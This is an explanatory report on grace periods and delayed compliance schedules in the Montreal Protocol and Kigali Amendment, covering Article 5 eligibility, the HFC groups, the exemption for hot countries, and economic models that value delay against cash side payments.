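# Grace periods and later deadlines as inducements to join environmental treaties, and whether AI safety agreements could use them

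## What a grace period in a treaty is and why one is offered

A treaty's grace period is a fixed time after a state becomes bound during which some obligations do not yet apply to it. The state is a full member from the day it joins, with a seat and a vote at meetings, but its cuts or bans begin later than those of other members. The best-known example is in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries that used little of those chemicals could delay meeting the limits by ten years. In 2016, members agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which extends the treaty to a newer family of cooling chemicals and sets different dates and reference years for several groups of states, an arrangement called a differentiated compliance schedule.

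*Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law* (Rajamani 2013), a set of slides for UN climate negotiators, gives two reasons for treating states differently, one principled and one practical. The principled reason is that states that did less harm or have fewer means should carry less of the burden. The practical reason is that a treaty works better when every state belongs to it, and commitments that fit a state's circumstances make joining easier. On the practical view, a grace period is an inducement, and treaties need inducements because nobody can force a government to join.

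### Free-riding, side payments and time

The ozone layer shields every country from ultraviolet light, including countries that do nothing to protect it. Free-riding means enjoying such a benefit while leaving others to provide it. The economist Scott Barrett compares free-riding to the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does best by not cooperating, although all would do better if all cooperated. Suppose ten similar states can each cut pollution at a cost of 3, and each cut is worth 1 to every state. If all ten cut, each gains 10, pays 3 and comes out 7 ahead. A state that stays out while the other nine cut comes out 9 ahead. If all ten reason this way, none of them cuts, and each gains nothing instead of 7.

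A court could enforce a bargain within a country, but Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no third party has that power between countries. A state may decline to sign a treaty, or sign it and later give notice and leave. Barrett also cautions that full membership does not prove that free-riding has stopped, since every state may join a treaty that demands very little and continue to free-ride as a member. A long enough grace period could have the same effect, attracting members without protecting much.

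Other states contribute to the damage but stay out because they care little about the remedy, usually because they are poor and have more pressing needs. Barrett doubts that it would be fair to punish such a state for refusing unless the others also compensate it for joining. This compensation is called a side payment, a benefit given to a state so that it joins an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Suppose joining would cost the state 5 and bring it 2, while the other members together would gain 6 if it joined. Any payment worth more than 3 and less than 6 would leave both sides better off. The payment can be money, technology or access to a market.

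A treaty can also offer countries more time to comply as an inducement to join. Paying later is less of a burden, since at 5 per cent interest a government needs to set aside only about 61 now to cover a bill of 100 in ten years. In the meantime, other countries may pay to develop substitutes, which a country with a later deadline can buy once they are cheaper.

A promise of extra time is easier to keep than a promise of money. Kapstein (2025), in *Side Payments in World Politics*, asked when side payments are credible, given that no one can enforce them. According to Princeton SPIA's *When do side payments between countries generate positive results*, he concluded that both sides are more likely to keep to the terms when the payment is inexpensive and politically easy to make. Rich countries have paid out billions less in climate finance than they committed. A grace period, by contrast,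 needs no yearly vote in any parliament, and the recipient has it once the treaty is in force.

The weakness of a grace period is that the state receiving it benefits first and does its part later, so the other members have to trust that it will. One game-theoretic analysis, *Who will win the ozone game?*, treats the ten-year delay in the Montreal Protocol as a cause of instability in the agreement. Richer members fund payments to joining states, whereas everybody bears the extra pollution that a delay causes.

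### The ozone problem in the 1980s

The chemicals at issue in 1987 were mainly chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. They cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays, blew plastic foam and cleaned electronic parts. They were cheap, stable and non-toxic, but their stability turned out to be harmful because it lets them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in rapid reactions that regenerate the chlorine atoms, so the same atoms go on destroying more, according to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency.

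Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed this mechanism in 1974. In March 1985, governments signed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, which generally required them to take "appropriate" measures but set no limits on any chemical. Two months later, Duval recounts, Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey reported major ozone losses over Antarctica for the third year running. Even so, DeSombre (2000) stresses in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that the 1987 negotiators had no clear evidence that human activity was destroying the ozone layer. They were asking governments to accept definite costs to prevent a harm that was only probable.

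Industrial countries had caused the problem. Their firms produced most of the CFCs, and their households and factories used them. Developing countries used very little per person, and most produced almost none. Based on figures from the time, a treaty among the rich countries alone would have covered most of the damage.

CFC consumption in developing countries was expected to grow. In *Projections of Consumption of Products Using Chlorofluorocarbons in Developing Countries*, RAND researchers Kohler, Haaga and Camm (1987) measured how ownership of cars and refrigerators, imports of air-conditioning machinery and use of aerosols rose with national income per head. They combined those relationships with population forecasts and assumed growth rates to project future demand. Refrigerators are among the things families buy as they leave poverty, and China and India had well over a third of the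 world's people. DeSombre cites an estimate from the time that the two countries alone would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. Cuts in Europe, Japan and North America could not have offset that growth for long. Production might also have moved to countries outside the treaty as members cut back, which economists call leakage.

So the states whose membership would matter most later had little at stake yet, and they had good reason to want more time. DuPont, the major American manufacturer, had stopped researching further substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986. Many of the substitutes that eventually reached the market sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. A government that signed in 1987 was committing itself to buy substitutes that did not yet exist, at an unknown price, and a ten-year delay removed much of that risk.

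The grace period had a drawback from the beginning, because it permitted the same growth in use that made it important for China and India to join. A developing country qualified only while its annual use stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person, and up to that ceiling it could legally use more each year. China and India had roughly 1.9 billion people in 1987, so the ceiling allowed them about 570,000 tonnes a year.

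### Where grace periods fit among the ways of treating states differently

Treaties can favour some members in several ways. The usual classification is Rajamani's (2006), which Castro (2013), in *Regime design and cooperation*, summarises as three kinds of differential treatment.

- **Different central obligations.** The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrial countries and none for developing countries.
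- **Different implementation.** The obligation is common to all, but some states carry it out later, measure it from other base years or face a softer response when they fail. Grace periods belong here, and the ten-year delay in the Montreal Protocol is the standard example.
- **Assistance.** Some states receive money, technology or training to help them comply, as developing countries do from the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund.

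In her 2013 slides Rajamani added legal form: an obligation can be binding for some states and voluntary for others.

Castro also lists the provisions of ten environmental agreements, from the World Heritage Convention of 1972 to the Kyoto Protocol. Nine offer financial assistance, but only the Montreal Protocol has a delayed compliance schedule. The UN climate convention of 1992 comes closest, with later deadlines for developing countries' reports. The list is short and stops before the Kigali Amendment, but it suggests that environmental negotiators have offered money far more often than extra time. Evidence about grace periods therefore comes mostly from the Montreal Protocol.

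All these arrangements rest on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which holds that all states share a duty to protect the environment, but those that did more harm or have more means owe more. Governments first put it in those words in the Rio Declaration of 1992, five years after the Montreal Protocol had applied the idea. Its legal force remains unsettled. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) finds that the International Court of Justice resolved some disputes about the principle and avoided others in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court accepted past as well as current emissions as a ground for treating states differently. It held that the principle guides the reading of existing rules and creates no new obligations, but did not decide whether it is binding law in its own right. A developing country can therefore cite the principle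 when it wants a later deadline, but it still has to negotiate for one.

Favouring some states can also drive others away. Susan Biniaz, long the US State Department's lead climate lawyer, considers Kyoto's division between states with and without emission limits a major reason the United States never joined. In *I Beg to Differ* (2017), she contrasts that division with the more varied arrangements governments agreed in 2015 and 2016, including the Kigali Amendment.

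### What a grace period is not

A grace period is one of several devices that postpone or lighten a duty. Another is lead time, the interval before a rule takes effect for everyone. The 1987 Protocol gave industrial countries until 1999 to halve their use of the main CFCs, and developing countries had ten more years. Lead time lowers the cost of complying for all members, but it offers a reluctant state nothing extra.

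An exemption removes a use or a state from the rule. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties may allow continued production for uses they agree are essential. They judge applications case by case and have turned some down. The aviation emissions scheme that governments adopted in 2016 exempts whole classes of country from its main phase, including the least developed and small island states. Some exemptions work much like short delays. Under the Kigali Amendment, for example, 34 very hot countries can claim a four-year exemption for certain kinds of equipment where no suitable alternative exists.

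A permanently weaker duty sets no date by which the favoured state must catch up. The Kyoto Protocol is the clear example, since it gave developing countries no emission limits and no schedule for acquiring any. The Kigali Amendment also leaves a small permanent difference. At the end of their timetable, most developing countries may keep using 20 per cent of their reference amount, against 15 per cent for industrial countries.

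A grace period ends on a known date, and the obligation then applies without further negotiation, at least formally. If a state has an exemption or a weaker duty instead, the other members have to negotiate again to bring it under the full obligation, and perhaps pay again.

### The terms of a timetable

The Montreal Protocol limits both production and consumption. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes of a chemical, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70, regardless of how much its factories and households used. Officials can therefore calculate consumption from factory and customs records instead of tracking products such as refrigerators.

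A baseline is a state's average level in named reference years, from which its later limits are calculated. A freeze is the date from which the state may not exceed that baseline. Percentage cuts follow, leading either to a phase-out, meaning zero apart from exemptions, or to a phase-down, which stops at a low level. DeSombre notes that developing countries' freeze on CFCs began in July 1999 at the level of 1995–97. Industrial countries had measured their first cuts from 1986.

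The choice of reference years can matter as much as the deadline. If a country's use of a controlled substance grows by 10 per cent a year, a baseline set ten years later is about 2.6 times as high, and any percentage cut from it leaves the country with that much more. A late schedule therefore gives such a country both more time and a higher baseline. The country also has a reason to use more during the reference years.

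### Three questions for the evidence

The Montreal Protocol's membership list doesn't show whether the grace period brought states in, because the treaty offered other inducements at the same time. It offered the prospect of financial help, and its non-party trade restrictions barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with states that stayed outside. A country that joined in 1992 may have done so for the extra time, the financial help or access to trade.

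The direct harm from delay is whatever the late starters emitted in the extra years. Castro describes a slower harm, which is that states with a privilege have reason to lobby to keep or widen it, and the treaty may become difficult to change as a result. Biniaz concedes that, past some point, an agreement would do more for the environment if it accommodated states less and had fewer members.

DeSombre thought the ozone case both remarkable and unusual. The chemicals were specific and man-made, their uses were fairly limited, and some of the firms that produced them stood to profit from the replacements. Partly because of conditions like these, a ten-year wait did limited harm. Other fields, including AI safety, may not share these conditions, so delay may not work as well there.

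## How the Montreal and Kigali timetables work

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gives developing countries later deadlines, so diplomats call the countries that qualify "Article 5 parties." The other members, mostly industrial countries, follow the ordinary dates in Articles 2A to 2J, each of which covers one family of chemicals. Governments have revised both sets of dates several times since 1987, changing the length of the developing countries' delay.

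### Who qualifies

To qualify for the Montreal Protocol's later deadlines, a country must be a developing country, a term that Article 5 leaves undefined, and its annual use of the main CFCs and of halons, a family of fire-extinguishing chemicals, must be below 0.3 kilograms per person. Officials weight each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, so a kilogram of halon 1301 counts as ten. Under the current text, on the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* page, a country could meet the limit on the day the Protocol took effect for it or at any later time until 1 January 1999, so one that was slightly over when it joined could still qualify by cutting back.

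A country does not automatically lose its developing-country status under Article 5 when it grows rich. *2024 Progress Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (Carvalho, Maranion and Walter-Terrinoni, 2024) notes that the United Arab Emirates still has a developing country's deadlines, although it receives no money from the Multilateral Fund. A country can give up this status by asking the other members to take it off the list of developing countries, as Slovenia did in 2000 and Malta in 2004.

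The ten-year grace period for developing countries runs from the dates in the treaty, and a government could not extend it by joining late. Industrial countries had to freeze their CFC use in July 1989, so developing countries had to freeze theirs in July 1999, whether they had joined in 1989 or in 1998.

### What a country could do while it waited

Article 5 grants the delay so that a country can "meet its basic domestic needs", a phrase that is not in the Protocol's list of definitions. The plain meaning of the phrase is that the extra time was for a country's own refrigerators, foam and spray cans, not for building up an export trade.

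Since most developing countries made almost no CFCs, the delay helped them only if other countries kept producing them. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allowed for this. At first, an industrial country could exceed its production limit by 10 per cent of its 1986 output to supply developing countries. After the industrial countries' phase-out in 1996, their factories could still make as much for developing countries each year as they had averaged in 1995–97. That allowance fell to 80 per cent in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010. The grace period gave CFC plants in rich countries a legal market for 14 years after most uses at home had ended. A developing country that still could not buy enough could notify the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, and the members then had to decide what to do.

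During the delay, a country's use could rise to at most 0.3 kilograms per person a year. From the freeze onwards, its limit was its average annual use in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country of 50 million people that used 4,000 tonnes a year in 1995–97 could legally use up to 15,000 tonnes a year until mid-1999, but only 4,000 after that. For a country this far below the cap, its use in those three years mattered much more than the cap.

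In 1990, governments rewrote Article 5 to tie the delay to aid. The new text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), states that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial help and technology transfer. A country that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because the help fell short may notify the Secretariat in writing. The members consider the case at their next meeting, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country until they decide.

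The country's obligations do not lapse when it sends the notice. But the clause makes the end of the grace period less firm than the dates suggest, because a developing country that misses a deadline can cite the richer members' failure to pay. From 1990 on, Article 5 offered both extra time and money, so the effect of either is hard to isolate.

### Why the gap was often more than ten years

Developing countries had to phase out CFCs by 2010, 14 years after industrial countries. The gap was originally ten years. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, with a ten-year delay for developing countries. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the industrial countries' deadline from 2000 to 1996, but the developing countries' deadline stayed at 2010. If the ten-year delay had still applied, developing countries would have had to finish by 2006.

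Article 5 left the matter to a review, which the members had to hold by 1995. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1995 in Vienna* (1995), the ten-year grace period counts from the measures agreed in London, so the developing countries' deadline stayed at 2010. This gave them no more time than they had expected in 1990. The gap between their deadline and the industrial countries' deadline grew because the industrial countries moved faster.

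The voting rules prevented industrial countries from shortening the grace period over the developing countries' objections. Governments can tighten the limits on a chemical already under control through an adjustment, which takes effect without ratification, according to *Summary report, 8–12 July 2024* (2024) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks. If the members cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, the London Amendment requires separate majorities of the Article 5 parties and of the other parties.

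The same sequence of events affected other chemicals.

| Chemicals | First limit: industrial | First limit: developing | Phase-out: industrial | Phase-out: developing | Gap at phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | 1989 | 1999 | 1996 | 2010 | 14 years |
| Halons | 1992 | 2002 | 1994 | 2010 | 16 years |
| Carbon tetrachloride (a solvent and CFC ingredient) | 1995 | 2005 | 1996 | 2010 | 14 years |
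| Methyl chloroform (a solvent) | 1993 | 2003 | 1996 | 2015 | 19 years |
| HCFCs | 1996 | 2013 | 2020 | 2030 | 10 years |

The first limits on CFCs, halons and both solvents took effect in developing countries exactly ten years after they did in industrial countries, because governments did not move the industrial countries' starting dates. The gap widened only for later steps. It is widest for methyl chloroform because the London timetable set a 2005 phase-out, which the ten-year delay turned into 2015 for developing countries, while industrial countries later agreed to stop in 1996.

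For HCFCs, the less damaging chemicals that replaced many CFCs, governments gave developing countries a separate timetable instead of a fixed delay. Developing countries froze their use in 2013 at a baseline equal to the average of 2009 and 2010, 17 years after the industrial countries' freeze. They then had to cut use from that baseline by 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020 and 67.5 per cent in 2025, and must reach zero in 2030. Industrial countries made their 35 per cent cut in 2004, 16 years earlier. Both groups may use small amounts for ten years after their phase-out dates, mainly to service old equipment. The limit is 0.5 per cent of the baseline a year for industrial countries and an average of 2.5 per cent a year for developing ones.

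Article 5 does not give developing countries extra time for every substance. They have to follow the general rule for hydrobromofluorocarbons, a little-used family of chemicals, without delay.

### The four Kigali schedules

The Kigali Amendment covers HFCs and measures them by warming effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. For earlier chemicals, the Protocol had at most one timetable for industrial countries and one for developing countries. Kigali splits each group in two, which *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Ozone Secretariat's draft briefing note for the tenth anniversary, describes as new for the Protocol. The industrial countries' schedules are in Article 2J, which the amendment added (Ozone Secretariat, *The Kigali Amendment (2016)*, 2016), and the developing countries' schedules are in Article 5.

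| Countries | HFC baseline years | HCFC allowance added to baseline | Freeze | Cuts below baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 2011–13 | 15% of HCFC baseline | None | 10% in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–13 | 25% of HCFC baseline | None | 5% in 2020, 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
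| Article 5, Group 1 | 2020–22 | 65% of HCFC baseline | 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 80% in 2045 |
| Article 5, Group 2 | 2024–26 | 65% of HCFC baseline | 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042, 85% in 2047 |

The ten Group 2 states are India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf monarchies: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain. All other developing countries, including China, are in Group 1.

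The amendment lets the members decide which developing countries may use Group 2's later dates, with no entry test like the 0.3-kilogram limit of 1987. They named the ten countries in a companion decision, *Decision XXVIII/2*. The Ozone Secretariat's briefing note describes them as hot countries where the substitutes for HFCs work less well. Nine of the ten are on the treaty's list of hot countries, but India is not, so it got its later dates through negotiation rather than a temperature rule.

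The baseline includes an HCFC allowance because many countries were still moving from HCFCs to HFCs during the baseline years. A baseline of HFCs alone would have missed the HCFC equipment that firms were about to replace. Group 1's allowance closely matches the legal limit, since developing countries could still use 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline in 2020–22. The limit averaged about 43 per cent over Group 2's baseline years, at 65 per cent in 2024 and 32.5 per cent in 2025 and 2026. Group 2 still adds 65 per cent, so its allowance is 50 per cent larger than the amount of HCFCs it could ordinarily use in those years.

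Group 2 also leaves most of its cutting to the end. Its members may use 70 per cent of their baselines until 2046 and only 15 per cent from 2047, a fall of 55 percentage points in one year, compared with a largest single fall of 30 points for Group 1. The concern that a state will take the extra time and then fail to deliver applies most strongly to Group 2, because its main cut comes 31 years after governments agreed to it.

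Group 2's later dates also make more factories eligible for funding. The Multilateral Fund helps convert factory capacity only if it existed by a cut-off date, which is 1 January 2020 for Group 1 and 1 January 2024 for Group 2. A production line that opened in 2022 can therefore qualify in Pakistan (Group 2) but not in Indonesia (Group 1).

### How a later baseline raises the ceiling

Suppose a country used 100 units of HFCs in 2020 and its use grows by 10 per cent a year. That rate is realistic, since the Secretariat's briefing note puts HFC consumption growth in 2016 at 10 to 15 per cent a year. This example leaves out the HCFC allowance to keep the arithmetic simple.

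Under Group 1 rules, the baseline is the country's average use in 2020, 2021 and 2022 (100, 110 and 121 units), so the ceiling from 2024 is about 110 units. Under Group 2 rules, the baseline is its average use in 2024, 2025 and 2026 (about 146, 161 and 177 units), so the ceiling from 2028 is about 162 units.

Group 2 status gives the country four more years before the freeze, and a ceiling 46 per cent higher because it is set after several more years of growth. Either way, the country would have to cut its use by 17 per cent to meet the freeze, from 133 units in 2023 to 110 without Group 2 status, or from 195 units in 2027 to 162 with it.

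The effect continues for decades. From 2028 to 2046, the Group 1 schedule allows total use of 12.8 times the annual baseline, and the Group 2 schedule allows 16 times, a quarter more if the baselines are equal. With the baselines in the example, the country could use about 1,412 units under Group 1 rules and about 2,585 under Group 2 rules, or 83 per cent more. The later baseline contributes more to that difference than the slower cuts do.

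The later baseline can even outweigh Group 2's deeper final cut. Group 2 countries must cut to 15 per cent of their baseline, and Group 1 countries to 20 per cent. But 15 per cent of the country's Group 2 baseline of 162 is about 24 units, while 20 per cent of its Group 1 baseline of 110 is about 22, so it would keep a slightly larger permanent allowance in Group 2. This happens whenever use grows by more than about 7.5 per cent a year between the two sets of baseline years.

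A later baseline is worth most as an inducement to countries whose use of the controlled substances is growing fastest. A country whose use is flat gains nothing from it, and a country whose use is falling loses.

### The exemption for very hot countries

Air conditioners lose cooling power and efficiency as the outside air gets hotter, and in 2016 some substitutes for HFCs were unproven in extreme heat. The exemption for hot countries deals with this problem separately from the group dates. It covers multi-split air conditioners (one outdoor unit serving several indoor ones), ducted split units, and ducted packaged units for commercial buildings.

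To qualify for the exemption for hot countries, a country must have averaged, over ten consecutive years, at least two months a year with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C. It must also be on the list of 34 countries attached to Decision XXVIII/2. A listed country must first notify the Secretariat at least a year before its freeze date, which for Group 2 states means by the start of 2027. The exemption lasts four years from the freeze, and the country must notify the Secretariat again every four years to keep it. The members review whether hot countries still need the exemption, on the advice of their technical panel.

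While a country exempts a quantity of HFCs, it cannot get money from the Multilateral Fund to phase that quantity down. The government therefore has to choose between more time and funding for the same chemicals, which is unusual under the Protocol.

Heat explains the exemption better than it explains who is in Group 2. Nine of the Group 2 states are on the list and can add the exemption to their later dates. The other 25 countries on the list, mostly in Africa, follow the Group 1 dates. Chad and Niger, for example, froze their baselines four years before India will, although they meet the temperature test and India does not.

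A related clause protects hot countries that still depend on HCFC-22, an older refrigerant. It directs members to put off judging a country that exceeds the HCFC limit in 2025 or 2026, just after the limit drops by half, if the excess is due to HCFC-22 in those three kinds of air conditioner. The country must be using the exemption, be on schedule in other sectors and ask for the deferral. Members also agreed to consider by 2026 whether to extend the deferral for two more years.

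### The option to postpone the 2028 freeze

In 2016, Group 2 also obtained the possibility of a later start. The members asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the expert body that advises them on substitutes, to review the available technology four or five years before 2028. They would then consider deferring the Group 2 freeze by two years, to 2030, to allow for growth "above a certain threshold" in the relevant sectors, though they did not specify the threshold. Group 2 has no right to the deferral, because the members committed only to consider it.

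A deferral would let the country in the example use a total of about 450 units in 2028 and 2029, instead of the 323 allowed under the ceiling. The difference of about 127 units is nearly four-fifths of a full year's allowance.

The panel's 2024 review gave little support to the case for deferral. Carvalho and colleagues found that substitutes with less warming effect were available for most refrigeration and air-conditioning uses. They compared Group 2 with other developing countries on the availability, cost, environmental soundness, safety and ease of maintenance of refrigerants, and on whether they were technically proven. Group 2 differed only on the last criterion, because local manufacturers or customers might hesitate to accept products already proven elsewhere. The panel did not judge whether any country could meet its deadlines and left the schedule to governments. Its findings describe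 the 2024 market, so they do not show that the separate group was unnecessary when governments created it in 2016.

Several Group 2 governments objected when the members discussed the review in Montreal that July. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain argued that it did not reflect conditions in countries where summer temperatures can pass 50°C. The European Union replied that the report described technical barriers with policy solutions. India and Bahrain then introduced a draft decision, co-sponsored by Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, whose title referred to a possible compliance deferral. The text contained only a request for more information about substitutes, and other delegates questioned whether the title matched the content. Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had not yet ratified the Kigali Amendment, so the 2028 freeze did not bind them and a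 later date could still have induced them to join.

Negotiators revised the draft again at the annual meeting that autumn and removed the reference to deferral from its title (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024). The members did not move the freeze in the final text, published by the Ozone Secretariat as *Decision XXXVI/10*, but they acknowledged that demand for cooling equipment could be considerable in several Group 2 states. They asked the panel to update its findings in its 2026 assessment, including those on the cost of substitutes and the obstacles to adopting them.

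Before their first deadline arrived, five of the ten states raised the possibility of more time. This offers some support for the worry that states with a privilege will try to widen it. But the five got a further study instead of an extension, which suggests that an option to extend a grace period does not necessarily lead to an extension when the other members have to agree.

The HFC freeze was still due in 2028 when the Ozone Secretariat circulated its draft briefing note in July 2026. The members met again in Kigali in November, and the Secretariat described the main results as a new budget for the Multilateral Fund and a set of technical and administrative decisions. It reported neither a deferral of the freeze nor an extension of the relief for HCFC-22. In 2027, governments expect to take up the panel's 2026 assessment, and Group 2 states will report the last of their baseline data.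 That year's annual meeting is the last before the freeze begins on 1 January 2028.

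## Formal models of delay as a payment

Economists compare extra time with money by discounting each future cost to the sum a government would have to set aside today to cover it.

### What a delay is worth to the state that gets it

Suppose that complying with a treaty costs a country an amount c at the end of every year, for ever, and that its government discounts at a rate r. The whole stream of costs is then worth c/r today, or 20c at 5 per cent. A delay of T years removes the first T payments and saves

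c × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r

| Length of delay | Saving at 5% (total cost 20c) | Saving at 10% (total cost 10c) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3.5c (18%) | 3.2c (32%) |
| 10 years | 7.7c (39%) | 6.1c (61%) |
| 20 years | 12.5c (62%) | 8.5c (85%) |

At a 5 per cent discount rate, a ten-year delay is worth 7.7 years of compliance costs. A less patient government saves a smaller sum but a larger share of its total cost, because it also discounts the costs after the delay more heavily. Each further year of delay is worth less than the one before, so doubling the delay to 20 years adds only 4.7 years of compliance costs.

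The formula assumes a constant yearly cost, but in a fast-growing country the cost may rise with the number of refrigerators and air conditioners. If it grows by 3 per cent a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent, a ten-year delay saves 8.7c out of a total of 50c, so the share saved falls from 39 to about 17 per cent. A fixed delay therefore saves a growing economy a smaller share of its costs than it saves a stagnant one, which gives growing countries a reason to ask for a later baseline as well.

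Substitutes often become cheaper during the wait. This adds more to the value of a delay if early movers are stuck with the early price. Suppose a factory can convert to a substitute for 100 today or for 50 in ten years. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the later price is worth 31 today, so the delay saves 69, compared with 39 if the price had stayed at 100.

The same holds for yearly costs when a country that switches early is locked into the expensive substitute. If the yearly cost drops from c to c′ for those who wait, the saving becomes [c − c′ × (1 + r)^−T] / r. When r is 5 per cent, halving the cost raises the value of a ten-year delay from 7.7c to 13.9c. Without lock-in, an early mover can adopt each cheaper substitute as it appears, so the delay saves only what the country would have paid during the wait. If the cost falls steadily to half over the ten years, that is about 5.5c, compared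 with 7.7c if it does not fall. Cheaper substitutes therefore make waiting more valuable mainly for investments that are hard to undo, such as refitting a foam plant.

If complying saves money, c is negative and waiting has a negative value. *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), by the Washington environmental policy institute IGSD, argues that the grace period helped developing countries in the 1990s but now works against their interests, and that a fast phase-down of HFCs costs less than a slow one. But a grace period only permits a country to wait, and a government that expects to gain by moving early can do so. The delay can hurt the country if its firms use the time badly, for instance by building plants for a chemical they will soon have to abandon.

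### Why delay alone does not make joining worthwhile

If the cost of 5 and benefit of 2 in the earlier example are yearly amounts, the state loses 3 a year by joining, a loss with a present value of 60 at a 5 per cent discount rate. A ten-year delay postpones both the cost of its cuts and the benefit from them, which reduces the present value of the loss to 37. A state that weighs nothing else will still stay out, because a delay of any length shrinks the loss without turning it into a gain.

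Something else has to make joining worthwhile. The cost could fall so far during the wait that complying becomes worthwhile even without other benefits. Membership could also bring a benefit that starts at once, such as the right to trade in the controlled chemicals. Without a delay, that benefit would have to be worth 3 a year to bring the state in. With a ten-year delay, 1.84 a year is enough at a discount rate of 5 per cent, and 1.16 at 10 per cent.

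Delay therefore reduces how large other inducements must be to persuade a government to join. Even if a government joined for trade or money, the grace period may have made a difference, because these might not have been enough without it.

### Delay compared with cash

The other members gain 6 a year once this state complies, which is worth 120 today if compliance starts immediately. A ten-year delay costs them 46 and gives the state 23, so they could give the state the same benefit in cash for half as much.

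This follows whenever the state's cuts are worth more to the other members than they cost the state, which is the only case in which the others have an economic reason to pay for them. Each year of delay then costs the others more than it saves the state. With cash alone, they would pay the state 60 to start immediately and be 60 better off, whereas with a ten-year delay they would still have to offer 37 in some other form and would be only 37 better off. Both are better for them than leaving the state outside, but delay is the more wasteful way to pay, unless costs are falling so fast that everyone would gain by waiting.

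The case for offering delay instead of cash is that promised cash may not arrive. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, notes large backlogs of payments under protocols that provide for transfers. In some models, payments bring in many more members, but these models assume that a core of states will cooperate and pay even when tempted to free-ride. Finus objects that the result follows almost trivially from that assumption, which also conflicts with the idea that nobody can force states to keep their promises.

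Offering money can also raise the price of cooperation. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Funding global public goods*, model donors who pay a recipient for a project that benefits everyone. If six donors each gain 1 a year from the project, any one of them acting alone would pay at most 1, but together they might pay up to 6. A recipient that expects them to form a multilateral fund therefore asks for more. When donors have similar interests and face few political constraints, the fund can leave them worse off, so they have a reason to commit not to create one. Similarly, a recipient could press for a longer delay if governments negotiated delays one country at a time. A uniform delay, like the ten years in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, leaves less room for such bargaining.

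In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier describe a drawback of uniform terms. A multilateral treaty offers every state the same agreement whatever its costs of complying, so it gives some states more incentive than they need to join. Separate deals fit each state better, but governments have to negotiate many more of them.

A uniform delay wastes less than a uniform cash payment because its value rises with the recipient's costs. At a 5 per cent discount rate, a ten-year delay is worth 77 to a state that would spend 10 a year on compliance and 7.7 to a state that would spend 1. The other members need not know either figure, which is useful because a government usually knows its own costs better than anyone else does and can gain by overstating them. Economists call this problem adverse selection. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental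 Agreements* treats a treaty as a contract in which developed "core" countries pay less developed ones to take part, as in the London negotiations of 1990. Unlike a delay, such payments have to be based on somebody's estimate of costs. However, states that would have joined anyway also receive the delay.

### Whether a slower schedule for some weakens the rest

The late starter's easier terms could also lead other members to do less, adding to the harm from its own pollution. Political scientists often assume a trade-off between broad treaties, which have many members, and deep ones, which demand a lot of each. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces this trade-off to one assumption, that all members must adopt the same policy.

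He illustrates it with an earlier model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Eleven states are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. The members of a treaty choose one common limit by majority vote, so the limit is the one the middle member prefers. That member is the sixth state if all eleven belong, but the third if only the five greenest do, which makes the limit much stricter. Admitting reluctant states thus loosens the limit for everyone. Oddly, the two greenest states in the small treaty could pollute more than they did before and still comply.

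In Gilligan's own model, each state can have a separate pollution limit. Every state has an ideal level for its own pollution and wants everyone else's to be zero, and its losses grow with the square of the distance from those ideals. One state proposes a list of members and a limit for each. The treaty takes effect if all the invited states accept; otherwise, bargaining goes to another round. An enforcement phase follows agreement, because states can cheat on a treaty they have signed. Gilligan also assumes that members cannot exclude outsiders from the benefits, which he considers the harder case for cooperation.

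Under these assumptions, reluctant states are worth including. Suppose a state would ideally emit 10 units, and the harm to each other state is the square of what it emits. Cutting from 10 to 9 makes it worse off by 1 and spares every other state 19. Even a state that will cut no further can therefore help the others at little loss to itself, and because its limit applies to it alone, admitting it does not loosen anyone else's. Gilligan finds that the trade-off between breadth and depth disappears and that broader treaties can even be deeper. He adds that the founders of the GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, invited states widely and admitted some of the most protectionist, including India.

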